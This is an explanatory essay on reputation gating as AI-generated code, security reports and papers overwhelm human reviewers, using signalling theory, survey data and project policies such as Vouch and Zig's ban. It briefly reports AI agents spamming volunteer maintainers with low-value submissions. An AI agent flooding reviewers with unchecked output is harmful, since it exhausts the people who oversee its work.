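# Reputation gating when AI floods human review with plausible submissions

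## Why cheap, plausible submissions overload human review

Reputation gating means deciding what human reviewers read, or read first, based on who sent it. The decision may rest on the sender's track record, endorsements from trusted people, account age or formal credentials. For example, a software project might accept code only from people whom an existing member has vouched for, or a mailing list might hold back messages from new accounts.

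Reputation gates existed before AI. They have become contentious because AI systems can now write competent-looking code changes, vulnerability reports, papers and proofs with almost no effort from the sender, and people still have to check them. Reviewers call the low-value submissions "AI slop". The sender may be a person, an organisation or an AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks with little or no supervision.

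### What reviewers do

In open-source software, anyone may read the code and propose a change, called a pull request. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes, either merges it into the project or closes it. Before that decision, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), reviewers work out what the change is for, assess its risks, ask for clarification, evaluate the tests and judge whether the project can safely take it on. Merged code then needs upkeep, often long after the person who sent it has moved on. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) points out that many of the people doing this work are volunteers with little time to spare.

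Open-source projects typically invite anyone to probe their code and report security flaws, and maintainers then go through each finding with the reporter and develop a fix, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Some projects also pay for valid reports, through what are called bug bounties. Maintainers cannot safely skim these reports, because ignoring a real flaw leaves every user of the software exposed.

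Journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which independent experts assess a manuscript before publication. The information scientist Nitin Verma writes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of this work, nearly always unpaid. At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), each paper in full review went to at least two human reviewers. More senior committee members then decided which papers advanced to a second round, with additional reviewers and a reply from the authors.

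In each setting, a person decides whether something enters a codebase or a scientific record that others will rely on. When an AI system wrote the submission, that decision is also human oversight of AI output, and it may be the only oversight if the sender checked nothing. Institutions have been reluctant to give up human control of these decisions. According to its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), AAAI left all decisions to humans even as it added AI-written reviews to its conference. *You can contribute if you* (2026), a study of open-source AI policies, argues that people must keep control of what a project accepts, rejects or maintains. But requiring humans to decide provides little oversight if no human has time to read the submissions. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests receive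 no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest.

### The cost asymmetry

Human review is overloaded because the effort of producing submissions has fallen relative to the effort of checking them. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) defines a "generation-verification asymmetry" as occurring when the effort of producing one more contribution falls faster than the effort of assessing it for correctness, safety, maintainability and accountability. Reviewers can therefore fall behind even as checking gets easier, provided that production gets easier faster.

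*Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, a February 2026 post by GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, argues that contributions have become easier to create but not easier to review. Maintainers agree. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) collects statements from projects, including one from Oh My Zsh, a tool for configuring the command line, that reads "review is the bottleneck. Not code generation." The maintainers of FastAPI, a framework for building web services, liken low-effort AI submissions to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a server more requests than it can handle.

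Faster writing does not make review faster, partly because reviewers look for more than correctness. Rahman and colleagues, who surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, distinguish correct changes from reviewable ones. A correct change may still be hard to review if it comes without a rationale, evidence of testing or anyone who will answer for it later. An AI-written pull request can have clean syntax, a polished description and its own generated tests, and still leave a maintainer unsure how it behaves in unusual cases or whether it fits the rest of the project. Somebody has to do the missing work, which the researchers call "reviewability debt".

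Reviewers have also lost some clues they once used. Maintainers quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) recall that a beginner's mistakes used to show where the beginner was confused, so reviewers knew what to explain. Language models hide that confusion. One maintainer compared the remaining work to "free work for robots".

The burden on reviewers probably comes more from the number of submissions than from the extra effort each one takes. Zhong and colleagues, also cited by Rahman's team, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. That increase is noticeable but too small to overwhelm a project by itself.

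AI can also do some of the checking, which could narrow the gap between the effort of producing a submission and the effort of reviewing it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI's 2026 conference in which an AI system wrote a critique of every paper in full review. It covered 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the widest margin on spotting technical errors. Yet 49.4% of the committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% reported that it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The organisers replaced no human reviewers, so the pilot added information without reducing anyone's workload.

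In a less encouraging experiment, Verma and his colleagues asked six OpenAI models to review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using the conference's own guidelines. Four models accepted nearly everything and the other two accepted about two-thirds, while the true acceptance rate was below 25%. These models received a plain prompt, whereas the AAAI system worked in several stages and had tools for running code and searching the literature. Stronger models now exist than those used in either study, and neither result settles how cheap a trustworthy check could become. For now, a machine critique costs cents, but a person still has to spend time making the decision.

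### How large the flood is

In October 2026, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, reported in *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* that 59% of surveyed maintainers had seen contributions grow since the rise of generative AI. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop. In projects with more than 50 contributors, 69% of maintainers had seen growth, and the estimated share of slop was 31%. Hilary Carter, the foundation's head of research, adds in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64% of maintainers of these large projects find that AI-assisted contributions have lengthened reviews. Burnout has narrowly overtaken code quality as their chief worry, with 63% naming burnout and 60% contribution quality, according to Rudra (2026) in *Red Hat Funded a Report*.

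The survey had 234 respondents, recruited largely through the newsletters and other channels of the foundation and its partners. The slop figure is an estimate by 111 of them, as nobody counted pull requests. People who feel overwhelmed may also be more likely to answer a survey about being overwhelmed. The 25% is best read as maintainers' impression of their own queues, which also implies that they consider three-quarters of what they receive not to be slop.

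In the same survey, respondents who use AI estimate that it cuts the time they spend writing code by 52% and the time they spend on reviews by more than 40% (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). If contributors keep working the same hours, they produce about 2.1 times as many changes. If each review takes 60% of the time it used to, total review work still rises by about a quarter (2.1 × 0.6 ≈ 1.25). A larger saving in review time would shrink that rise, and a saving of 52% would cancel it. This calculation leaves out people who could not have written a patch before, and agents that submit without taking up anyone's time.

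Security reports have increased more sharply. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios in March 2026 that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week and that some projects now receive hundreds at once. A maintainer may spend two to eight hours on each report, so the old rate required 4 to 24 hours of work a week. A batch of 100 reports would take 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty weeks of full-time work for one person.

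AAAI's 2026 conference drew nearly 29,000 papers to its main track, from more than 75,000 authors (AAAI, 2026). Roughly 23,000 passed compliance checks, nearly twice as many as the conference had reviewed a year earlier. To cope, the organisers expanded the programme committee to over 28,000 people, nearly three times its previous size. But Biswas and colleagues note that recruiting so widely may bring in less experienced reviewers. The organisers later wrote on the AAAI blog that a single hiccup at that scale could have become "genuinely unmanageable".

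A later figure is consistent with this: in an October 2026 social media post, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations, another large AI meeting, at about 60,000. AI tools are unlikely to account for all of the growth. AI research would be attracting more authors even without these tools, and submission counts do not show how papers were written.

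### Two errors, and two kinds of flood

A reviewer can err by accepting something bad, such as a code change that opens a security hole, or by rejecting something good, such as a report of a real flaw that reads like slop. The second error is a false rejection, and it includes valid submissions that nobody opens. Guarding against one error makes the other more likely. For example, a maintainer who closes everything doubtful will merge fewer bad changes but lose more good ones.

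How often each error occurs depends on the base rate and on reviewers' capacity. The base rate is the share of submissions from a given group that are valid. If 5 of every 100 reports from new accounts describe a real flaw, the base rate for new accounts is 5%. Capacity is the number of submissions reviewers can check in the time they have. If each report takes four hours to check, a maintainer with 40 hours can check ten.

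Suppose *N* submissions arrive, a fraction *p* of them are valid, and reviewers can read only *C*. If reviewers choose without knowing which are valid, they leave on average *p*(*N* − *C*) valid submissions unread. The table applies this formula to two invented floods of 100 reports, one mostly invalid and one mostly valid, with a review capacity of ten.

| | Valid reports among 100 | Valid reports left unread, picking blindly | Valid reports left unread, sorting perfectly |
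|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of bad submissions (base rate 5%) | 5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Flood of good submissions (base rate 80%) | 80 | 72 | 70 |

When most submissions are bad, the maintainer mainly needs a way to sort them. Any method that picks out the five real reports, whether by sender or by content, lets the maintainer handle all of them in half the available time. If eighty reports are valid, even perfect sorting barely helps, because the maintainer has time to review only ten. The maintainer then needs more capacity or a way to tell which valid reports are urgent. The table understates the workload, since the problems described in valid reports also take time to fix.

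Reviewers face floods of both poor and good submissions. The slop in the Linux Foundation survey is the familiar kind, and people can produce it without bad intentions. GitHub stresses that most contributors act in good faith, and that even well-meant submissions can overwhelm maintainers if enough of them arrive. The flood of good submissions is newer. In early 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries during initial testing, and the security company Aisle used its own agent to find three in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The same project can also receive one kind of flood after the other. This happened between 2025 and April 2026 at curl, a data-transfer tool whose lead developer is quoted by Zorz. A defence built for one kind may therefore remain in place after the conditions that justified it have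 changed.

Some communities have responded by limiting or stopping contributions. Maintainers quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* describe no longer assigning tasks to outsiders, blocking contributors for the first time in a project's ten years, and groups within the Python community taking a year off because of burnout. Refusing all submissions prevents bad acceptances but also rejects good work.

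Reviewers who cannot read everything have three main ways to choose what to read. They can judge the sender, which is what a reputation gate does. They can judge the submission through an evidence check, a quick test that runs before any person reads it. Such evidence might be a working exploit for a claimed security flaw, a test that fails without the proposed change and passes with it, or a proof that a computer has verified. Or they can charge a fee or deposit, or limit how much anyone may submit, as GitHub now allows projects to do with pull requests. The choice among these, or of a combination, depends on how much reviewing time each saves, how many good submissions it wrongly rejects, and who is harmed when it goes wrong.

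## What signalling theory says happens when effort becomes cheap

Before AI, a clear bug report or a well-argued paper took time and knowledge to write, so many people with nothing to report never wrote one. This did some of the reviewers' sorting for them. Economists call such a write-up a signal, which informs the receiver because it is harder for some senders to produce than for others. Signalling theory explains why a careful write-up once helped reviewers choose, and what they are likely to use instead when it no longer does.

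### Spence's job-market model

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) describes an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. The employer can see some attributes that applicants cannot change, such as age, and Spence calls these indices. Applicants can acquire others, such as education, by spending money or time or enduring strain, and he calls these signals. His critical assumption is that more productive applicants can acquire a signal with less money, time or strain. Without that difference, everyone facing the same rewards would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

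In Spence's example, members of Group I produce 1 and members of Group II produce 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but *y* units of it cost *y* to Group I and only *y*/2 to Group II. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else, applicants will choose either no education or exactly *y*\*, because any other amount costs more without raising their pay.

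- A member of Group I earns 1 without education and keeps 2 − *y*\* with it, so they stay out if *y*\* is above 1.
- A member of Group II keeps 2 − *y*\*/2 with education, so they acquire it if *y*\* is below 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. The people hired turn out as productive as the employer expected, so the employer has no reason to change the rule. Economists call this a separating equilibrium.

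The same reasoning applies to submissions, where an able sender has a valid submission and an unable sender has an invalid one. Suppose either sender gains 6 if the reviewer reads the submission, and the reviewer reads only careful write-ups. The costs below are invented.

| | Able sender | Unable sender |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the reviewer reads it | 6 | 6 |
| Cost of a careful write-up before AI | 2 | 10 |
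| Net gain from writing before AI | 4 | −4 |
| Cost of a careful write-up with AI | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net gain from writing with AI | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Before AI, only able senders write, so the reviewer can trust a careful write-up. This holds as long as the effort a write-up takes is below 6 for able senders and above 6 for unable ones.

### What changes when AI cuts the cost

With AI, every potential sender submits a write-up. Suppose 20 of 100 potential senders are able. Before AI, only those 20 submitted, and all their write-ups were valid. Now the reviewer receives 100 write-ups, and 20% are valid, which is the share of able people among the potential senders. The reviewer can no longer learn anything about the sender from a careful write-up, an outcome economists call pooling.

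Senders still have a reason to submit when the reviewer lacks time to read everything. If the reviewer blindly picks 20 of 100 write-ups, each sender has a one-in-five chance of being picked and an expected gain of 1.2 (0.2 × 6), which is more than the 0.5 in effort that writing takes. New senders have a reason to keep joining until there are 240 write-ups and the chance falls to one in twelve. An able sender who still wrote by hand, with an effort of 2, would lose out on average once there were more than 60 write-ups.

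Senders can't safely skip the write-up either. Spence showed that a requirement can persist after it no longer conveys information, because anyone who fails to meet it looks incapable. A pull request template with sections for a rationale and a test plan could become such a requirement, with AI filling in every section and no contributor daring to leave one blank.

The old signal was also unfair to some able people. Suppose writing in a second language raises the effort an able sender needs from 2 to 7. Before AI, that sender stays silent, and the reviewer never sees a valid submission. AI removes this false rejection along with the signal.

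Submissions can still be informative when AI makes them easier to write. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models the quality of a pitch as the sum of the sender's effort, their expertise, the boost they get from AI and random noise. A boost unrelated to expertise adds noise, so evaluators make more mistakes. They make fewer if experts gain much more from AI than non-experts do, because the gap in quality between the two groups' pitches widens. In the worked example, the write-up would remain as trustworthy as before if AI cut the able sender's cost to 0.5 but left the unable sender's at 10. The effect therefore depends on whom AI helps most, which may differ between security reports, where an expert can steer the tool and check what it finds, and cover letters.

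### When a write-up becomes cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, whatever it says. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much such messages can convey when a better-informed sender advises a receiver whose decision affects them both. In Spence's model, the difference in cost keeps senders honest even though they all want the same job. Cheap talk has no such difference, so only shared interests can keep senders honest.

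Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) points out that one possible outcome is always "babbling", in which the sender's words bear no relation to the truth and the receiver ignores them. In some settings it is the only possible outcome, for instance when the sender wants the receiver to say yes whatever the facts. Someone who submits AI-written reports in the hope of a bounty is close to this case, but a user who wants a crash fixed is not, because that user gains little from having the maintainer look for a flaw that does not exist.

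Between these extremes, cheap talk conveys coarse information. Suppose a flaw's severity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the reporter wants the maintainer to treat it as 0.1 more severe than it is. If the reporter gave an exact figure, the maintainer would expect it to be inflated. Under the standard assumptions in Wolitzky's notes, the reporter can credibly say only whether the severity is below or above 0.3. The maintainer then responds as if it were 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A reporter whose flaw is exactly at 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so has nothing to gain by lying. If the reporter wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even a message this coarse is not credible.

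A comparison can be credible even when praise is not. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller cares only about making a sale, but can credibly say which good is better, which raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same logic, a researcher with two findings might credibly tell a maintainer which to read first. Wolitzky doubts that this result is robust, since a seller with even a slight preference between the goods might choose the message based on that preference.

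### Can reviewers restore the signal?

If AI makes one page trivial to write, a reviewer could ask for ten, or for a longer test report. In Spence's model, this works only if each addition still takes unable senders more effort than able ones. Suppose acceptance is worth 6 units of effort to every sender, and a page written with AI takes an able sender 0.5 units and an unable one 0.8. Eight pages then take the able sender 4 units and the unable one 6.4, so only the able sender complies. The same is true of any length between 7.5 and 12 pages. If a page takes both senders 0.5 units, no length separates them, because both comply up to 12 pages and neither does beyond that.

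Even when asking for more works, it burdens both senders and reviewers. The able sender in this example spends 4 units of effort, twice as much as before AI, to convey the same fact. Spence noted that raising the threshold above the minimum would "improve the quality of the sorting not one bit" and only use up resources. Spence's employer also observes education without effort, whereas a reviewer has to read the eight pages, so a longer requirement uses up the time it was meant to save unless software can check it.

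A higher requirement may also restore the signal only in part. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), AI saves the less able more effort, so over some range they adopt it while the able keep working by hand. A requirement can be high enough that the less able would not all imitate the able, but some of them still would. Suppose, with the same 20 able and 80 unable senders, that a write-up takes effort worth 2 for the unable and 1 for the able. Suppose also that the chance of a reading equals the share of write-ups that are valid. If all 80 unable senders wrote, that share would be 20% and each would expect to gain only 1.2, less than the effort is worth. If 40 of them drop out, the share rises to one third and the expected gain rises to 2, so the remaining 40 have no reason to leave.

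*AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) considers signals that senders can buy as well as earn. When the price is low enough, the least able senders make no effort. The model still has an outcome in which more able senders show higher signals, but reviewers could hardly count on it, because it depends on which of several equally rewarding signals each sender happens to choose.

The other response is to switch to a signal that AI does not make easier to produce. A bond that the reviewer refunds for valid submissions costs an able sender little, and a sender with a good reputation risks damaging it by wasting a reviewer's time. An evidence check is further from Spence's model, in which an employer uses education to judge a person, because the reviewer needs to know only whether the submission is valid. A sender with no real flaw to report cannot supply a working exploit, however easy writing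 becomes. If AI enables an unskilled sender to produce a working exploit, the reviewer has still received a valid report.

### Evidence from job applications

The most detailed measurements come from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) analysed 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on the freelance platform Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application contained a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it fitted the job. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying.

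Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the proposals worked much as Spence's model predicts. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals, and workers with better-tailored proposals were more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. A proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Workers spent only about a minute and a half on each application on average.

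By spring 2024, the same improvement was worth only $14.85. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, those that took longer to write now tended to score lower, and proposal scores no longer predicted five-star work. The time a worker spent still predicted it, but employers could not see that time. Proposal scores varied more than before, but employers had largely stopped caring about the differences. The value of a good proposal fell by 42%, a large loss but not the complete pooling in the worked example.

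These figures do not show how able the hired workers were. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT and simulated a market in which proposals conveyed no information and everything else stayed the same. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to charge more, which put them at a disadvantage when workers competed on price. Employers were almost no worse off, because they paid about 5% less on average. Maintainers don't pay for submissions, so they have no such saving, and the same loss of information would probably hurt them more.

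The simulation estimates the shift in an extreme case, since real proposals kept some value. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also studies Freelancer, likewise found that AI made cover letters less informative, but found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages changed. The matching result fits the simulation, in which the share of jobs filled barely moved while the mix of people hired changed considerably. The wage result fits less well. The study suggests that employers on the platform had other credible signals, and that markets without such signals could fare worse.

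*Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved the letters of weaker applicants most. These applicants did not get more interviews, because the improvements were in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on high-quality letters written by people.

Cowgill and colleagues tested the effect in a 2023 experiment. They had 343 participants write job or start-up pitches in one field they knew and one they did not, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Then 801 evaluators with experience in the field judged how likely each writer was to be an expert. ChatGPT raised the ratings of the pitches and increased evaluators' errors by 4–9%. Evaluators put the average chance of expertise at 45% with or without AI, but with AI they found it harder to tell experts from the rest. With AI, they also offered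 $39.37 instead of $37.27 for a costlier check, such as a background investigation.

The effect on errors is modest and depends on the measure. The simplest measure, the squared gap between the evaluators' estimates and the truth, rose from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could be chance. The pitches were already a weak signal of expertise. Across the whole experiment, evaluators gave 36% of the real experts and 32% of the non-experts a better than 60% chance of being experts. Evaluators also knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, while reviewers of real submissions often do not know whether AI was used. Evaluators judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately when those writers had access to AI, because it helped the experts among them more than the non-experts.

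### Evidence from research papers

Polished prose has lost value as a guide to research too. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is an observational study of 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. The researchers used word patterns in the abstracts to detect AI assistance and a standard readability formula to measure the complexity of the writing. As a proxy for quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

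More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a large machine learning conference.

The worked example predicts only that polish would become uninformative, so a reversal goes beyond the theory's prediction. Perhaps researchers with weaker results rely more on AI. Reviewers may also mark down prose that sounds machine-written, in which case the scores partly reflect style rather than the quality of the research. The study does not establish cause and effect, so it cannot settle whether either explanation is right. Its detector also probably misses authors who edit AI text heavily, and all of its data predate today's much stronger models, whose prose may be harder to distinguish from a careful author's.

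Kusumegi and colleagues also found signs that AI helps able researchers whom the effort of writing had held back. After researchers began using AI, their output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the archive, compared with that of similar researchers who had not. The rise was 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom probably write in English as a second language. Their additional papers give reviewers more work, but some present research that might otherwise have stayed unwritten.

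### Why reviewers turn to what they know of the sender

When every write-up looks competent, a reviewer can still use base rates. Suppose that 60% of submissions from people with earlier accepted work are valid, against 5% from new accounts. A reviewer with time for ten submissions would find, on average, six valid ones in the first group and fewer than one in the second. The reviewer could favour the first group for this reason alone, without disliking newcomers. In Spence's terms, the signal has gone and only indices remain. Spence counted service and police records as indices, since nobody can change their past. A record of merged pull requests is similarly fixed when a new submission arrives, although the sender had to earn it earlier.

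Employers on Freelancer appear to have shifted from relying on proposals to relying on reputation. Galdin and Silbert estimate that as the value of a better proposal fell, the value of a one-standard-deviation better reputation score rose from $27.96 to $46.24. Employers had good reason to rely on reputation, because it still predicted five-star work after proposals no longer did. But part of the rise may have come from the way the platform lists applicants. It ranks them largely by reputation, which favours those at the top when employers are short of time, and applications per job more than doubled. The estimate covers only applications that employers probably looked at, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

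Dropping the write-up can even be efficient. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) gives an example in which a test that takes effort selects the same applicants as a ranking by their observable traits. The employer loses nothing by abandoning the test, and applicants save the effort of taking it.

But observable traits may be a poor substitute for the lost signal. In Galdin and Silbert's model, workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in the ability that proposals had revealed. Most of the variation was among workers with the same visible characteristics. This figure may not apply to open source, where a maintainer who has worked with a contributor for years knows far more about them than a platform score can show. It is more relevant to gates that use limited information such as account age.

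Some of what a reviewer knows about a sender has little to do with past work. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that journal editors may rely more on pedigree and institutional affiliation, which would undo some of AI's benefit to outsiders. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer would pay about $75 more for a worker from Europe than for one from South Asia, with everything else in the model equal. Galdin and Silbert could not tell how much of that gap was prejudice and how much reflected beliefs about skills that proposals did not reveal.

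In Spence's model, such differences can also last. Because the employer judges each applicant as an average member of their group, two groups with the same mix of ability can face different thresholds, for example 1.1 for one and 1.9 for the other. Both thresholds lie between 1 and 2, so each sorts its own group correctly, and the employer never sees a reason to change either. If the employer's beliefs drive a group out of the market, the employer gets no new evidence about that group. A reviewer who stopped reading newcomers' submissions would likewise be unable to notice if the newcomers' base rate had risen from 5% to 50%.

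## The case for judging the sender

People who defend reputation gates argue that, when reviewers cannot read everything, starting with known senders leaves fewer valid submissions unread than picking blindly.

In an invented example, a software project receives 200 security reports a week, and its maintainers have time to review 40. Known senders, whose earlier reports the project has accepted, send 40 reports, of which 30% are valid. Unknown senders send the other 160, of which 2.5% are valid. The reports therefore describe 16 real flaws, 12 from known senders and 4 from unknown ones.

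| | Valid reports found | Missed from known senders | Missed from unknown senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 40 at random | 3.2 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Review only known senders | 12 | 0 | 4 |

The gate finds nearly four times as many real flaws as random review. It misses all four valid reports from unknown senders, but random review would have missed 3.2 of those. With the gate, the project loses 0.8 valid reports a week from unknown senders and gains 9.6 from known ones.

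All of the gain comes from the difference between the two groups' base rates. If 8% of reports from each group were valid, reading only known senders would find 3.2 real flaws, the same as reading at random. The example's overall rate of 8% is realistic. HackerOne runs a platform for reporting security flaws, and its *Introducing Reputation*, last edited in 2015, put the average share of valid reports at 19%. The share was as low as 6% for some organisations on the platform and 4.6% for Facebook's own programme. HackerOne built its reputation scores to deal with invalid reports, years before language models could write a report.

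Some maintainers prefer to review known senders' reports first without excluding anyone. In the example, this has the same result as excluding unknown senders, because the known senders' 40 reports take up the whole week. With time for 60 reviews, the maintainers would also review 20 reports from unknown senders and find an average of 0.5 real flaws among them.

### A record takes time to build

In *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026), the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto argues that effort no longer filters submissions now that AI can produce them. Someone can use AI to generate a competent patch in minutes, but cannot use it to acquire a record of patches merged two years ago.

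A reporter's record also summarizes checks that other reviewers have already made. Suppose 60% of a careful reporter's reports are valid, compared with 5% of a careless one's, and only one reporter in 20 is careful. If AI lets both write equally well, a polished report from a stranger has about an 8% chance of being valid. Now suppose the reporter has sent four earlier reports, and two were valid. A careful reporter would have that record 34.6% of the time and a careless one 1.4% of the time. This raises the chance that the reporter is careful from 5% to 57%, and the maintainer can estimate, without opening the next report, that it has about a 37% chance of being valid.

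The calculation assumes that senders still work as they did when they built their records. If a careful researcher starts forwarding an AI agent's findings unchecked, their record becomes a less reliable guide to how often their submissions are valid. Records also become less useful over time, as more of each one dates from after capable AI arrived, and some people fake theirs outright.

### A record is something to lose

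Defenders of gates answer the worry that trusted senders will turn careless by arguing that these senders would lose their good standing, which is valuable to them. Economists analyse this as a repeated game, in which the same people deal with each other many times and can respond to past behaviour. A sender has reason to stay careful if the future value of good standing exceeds the one-off gain from abusing it.

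Let *v* be what good standing is worth to the sender each week, *δ* the chance that they will still have a use for it the following week, and *g* the one-off gain from abuse. If reviewers always notice abuse and then withdraw the standing for good, the sender loses *δv* + *δ*²*v* + *δ*³*v* and so on, which adds up to *δv*/(1 − *δ*). The condition is therefore

*δv*/(1 − *δ*) > *g*.

Suppose good standing is worth 1 a week and abuse brings in 6 once. A sender with a 90% chance of still needing the standing each week can expect to lose 9 if caught, which is more than the gain. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is only 1, so the sender comes out ahead by abusing the system. If reviewers notice abuse only half the time, the first sender's expected loss falls from 9 to 4.5, which is also less than the gain.

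The threat of losing a reputation influences people who expect to submit again, but it has little effect on someone who wants a single bounty or can quickly rebuild their standing under another name.

A gate relies on senders having a reputation they want to protect, and it can also give them a reason to protect it. When the maintainers in the example pick reports at random, every report has a one-in-five chance of being read, whatever the sender's standing. Once they read known senders first, good standing guarantees a reading, so it becomes worth keeping. However, a trusted account also becomes more useful to someone who wants to abuse it. HackerOne gives senders further reasons to protect their standing. According to its *Reputation*, a high score makes researchers eligible for invitations to private bounty programmes, and a falling one limits how many reports they can submit.

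### Review as an investment in people

In open-source projects, a review can also help train a future colleague. Loris Cro, employed by the Zig programming language's foundation to look after its community, describes how this works in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). Helping a newcomer finish a change often takes maintainers more effort than making it themselves. They help anyway because most of a contributor's value comes later, as the person becomes more skilled and trusted. Cro calls this "contributor poker", after the saying that you play the person and not the cards. Frank Denis, one of the contributors Zig bet on, went on to do extensive work on its cryptography library.

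Suppose, using invented numbers, that guiding a newcomer's first pull request takes maintainers five hours and the change itself saves the project two. If one newcomer in ten stays and later saves the project 50 hours, the expected return is seven hours (2 + 0.1 × 50), and the maintainers should help. If AI brings in so many passing contributors that only one in fifty stays, the expected return falls to three hours, less than the five spent on guidance.

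Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the query engine Apache DataFusion and related projects, explains in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) that Lamb used to put newcomers first. The projects were short of people to write code, and teaching newcomers was an investment in the community. By October 2026, code was arriving far faster than anyone could review it. Some contributors opened ten or more pull requests in a day, so DataFusion limited how many a person may have open. Lamb's review comments often drew what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes, so neither side learned much. Long-standing contributors sometimes waited weeks for a review, and larger pieces of work stalled.

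Lamb now plans to give priority to pull requests that meet any of these descriptions:

- The author uses the software, and so knows which changes would help and has a reason to see them through.
- The author has contributed before, which gives Lamb confidence in their work and their willingness to respond to feedback.
- Other contributors have already approved the change, especially those with authority to merge code.
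- The author's GitHub account is over a year old and has a reasonable history of contributions to other projects.

This rule is looser than a strict reputation gate. A newcomer who uses the software can qualify on the first day, and a colleague's approval is partly a judgement of the code. Lamb concedes that the plan creates a "chicken-and-egg problem" for people trying to establish a record. Lamb is confident that motivated contributors will find a way, but the post gives no evidence for this.

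Zig adopted a different rule for much the same reasons. It still tries to invest in newcomers, but it bans contributions written with language models. Cro reports that most such contributions to Zig were poor, including changes that did not compile and first pull requests of 10,000 lines. Some contributors denied using a model, then pasted its mistaken answers into the discussion. Cro accepts that a person could use AI and still be a valuable contributor, but considers it irrational to bet on AI users when plenty of other people want to join. Critics object that nobody can reliably detect AI-written code. Cro answers that they have misunderstood the policy, which is meant to help the project choose people to work with for years.

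The ban has not solved the shortage of reviewing time. Cro admits that good pull requests have gone unreviewed for long periods, and that Zig may have lost valuable contributors as a result. It is also unclear what Zig has lost because of the ban. The programmer Willison (2026) describes how the developers of Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, made their own version of Zig compile Bun four times faster but, because of the ban, did not plan to offer the change to Zig. A core Zig contributor replied that the project would have declined the patch anyway, since it had implications for the design of the language.

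The investment argument is stronger for code than for security reports. A project has to maintain the code it merges, so it gains if the author stays to help, but a report of a serious flaw is worth nearly as much if the reporter never returns.

### Vouch

Hashimoto released Vouch in February 2026, as a tool that any project can add to its GitHub page. Ghostty, Hashimoto's terminal program, uses it. In its strictest form, the process runs as follows:

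1. A newcomer opens an issue, which is a public discussion thread, and asks to contribute.
2. A maintainer replies with the word "vouch", and the software adds the newcomer's username to a text file.
3. When anyone opens a pull request, an automatic check looks for the author in that file. Bots and people who can already edit the code pass without being listed.
4. If the author is missing from the file, the software closes the pull request.
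5. If someone behaves badly, a maintainer can reply "denounce", with a reason if they wish, and the file then marks that person as blocked.

Projects can choose milder settings. One admits everyone except people a maintainer has denounced, although a blocked person could get around that with a new account.

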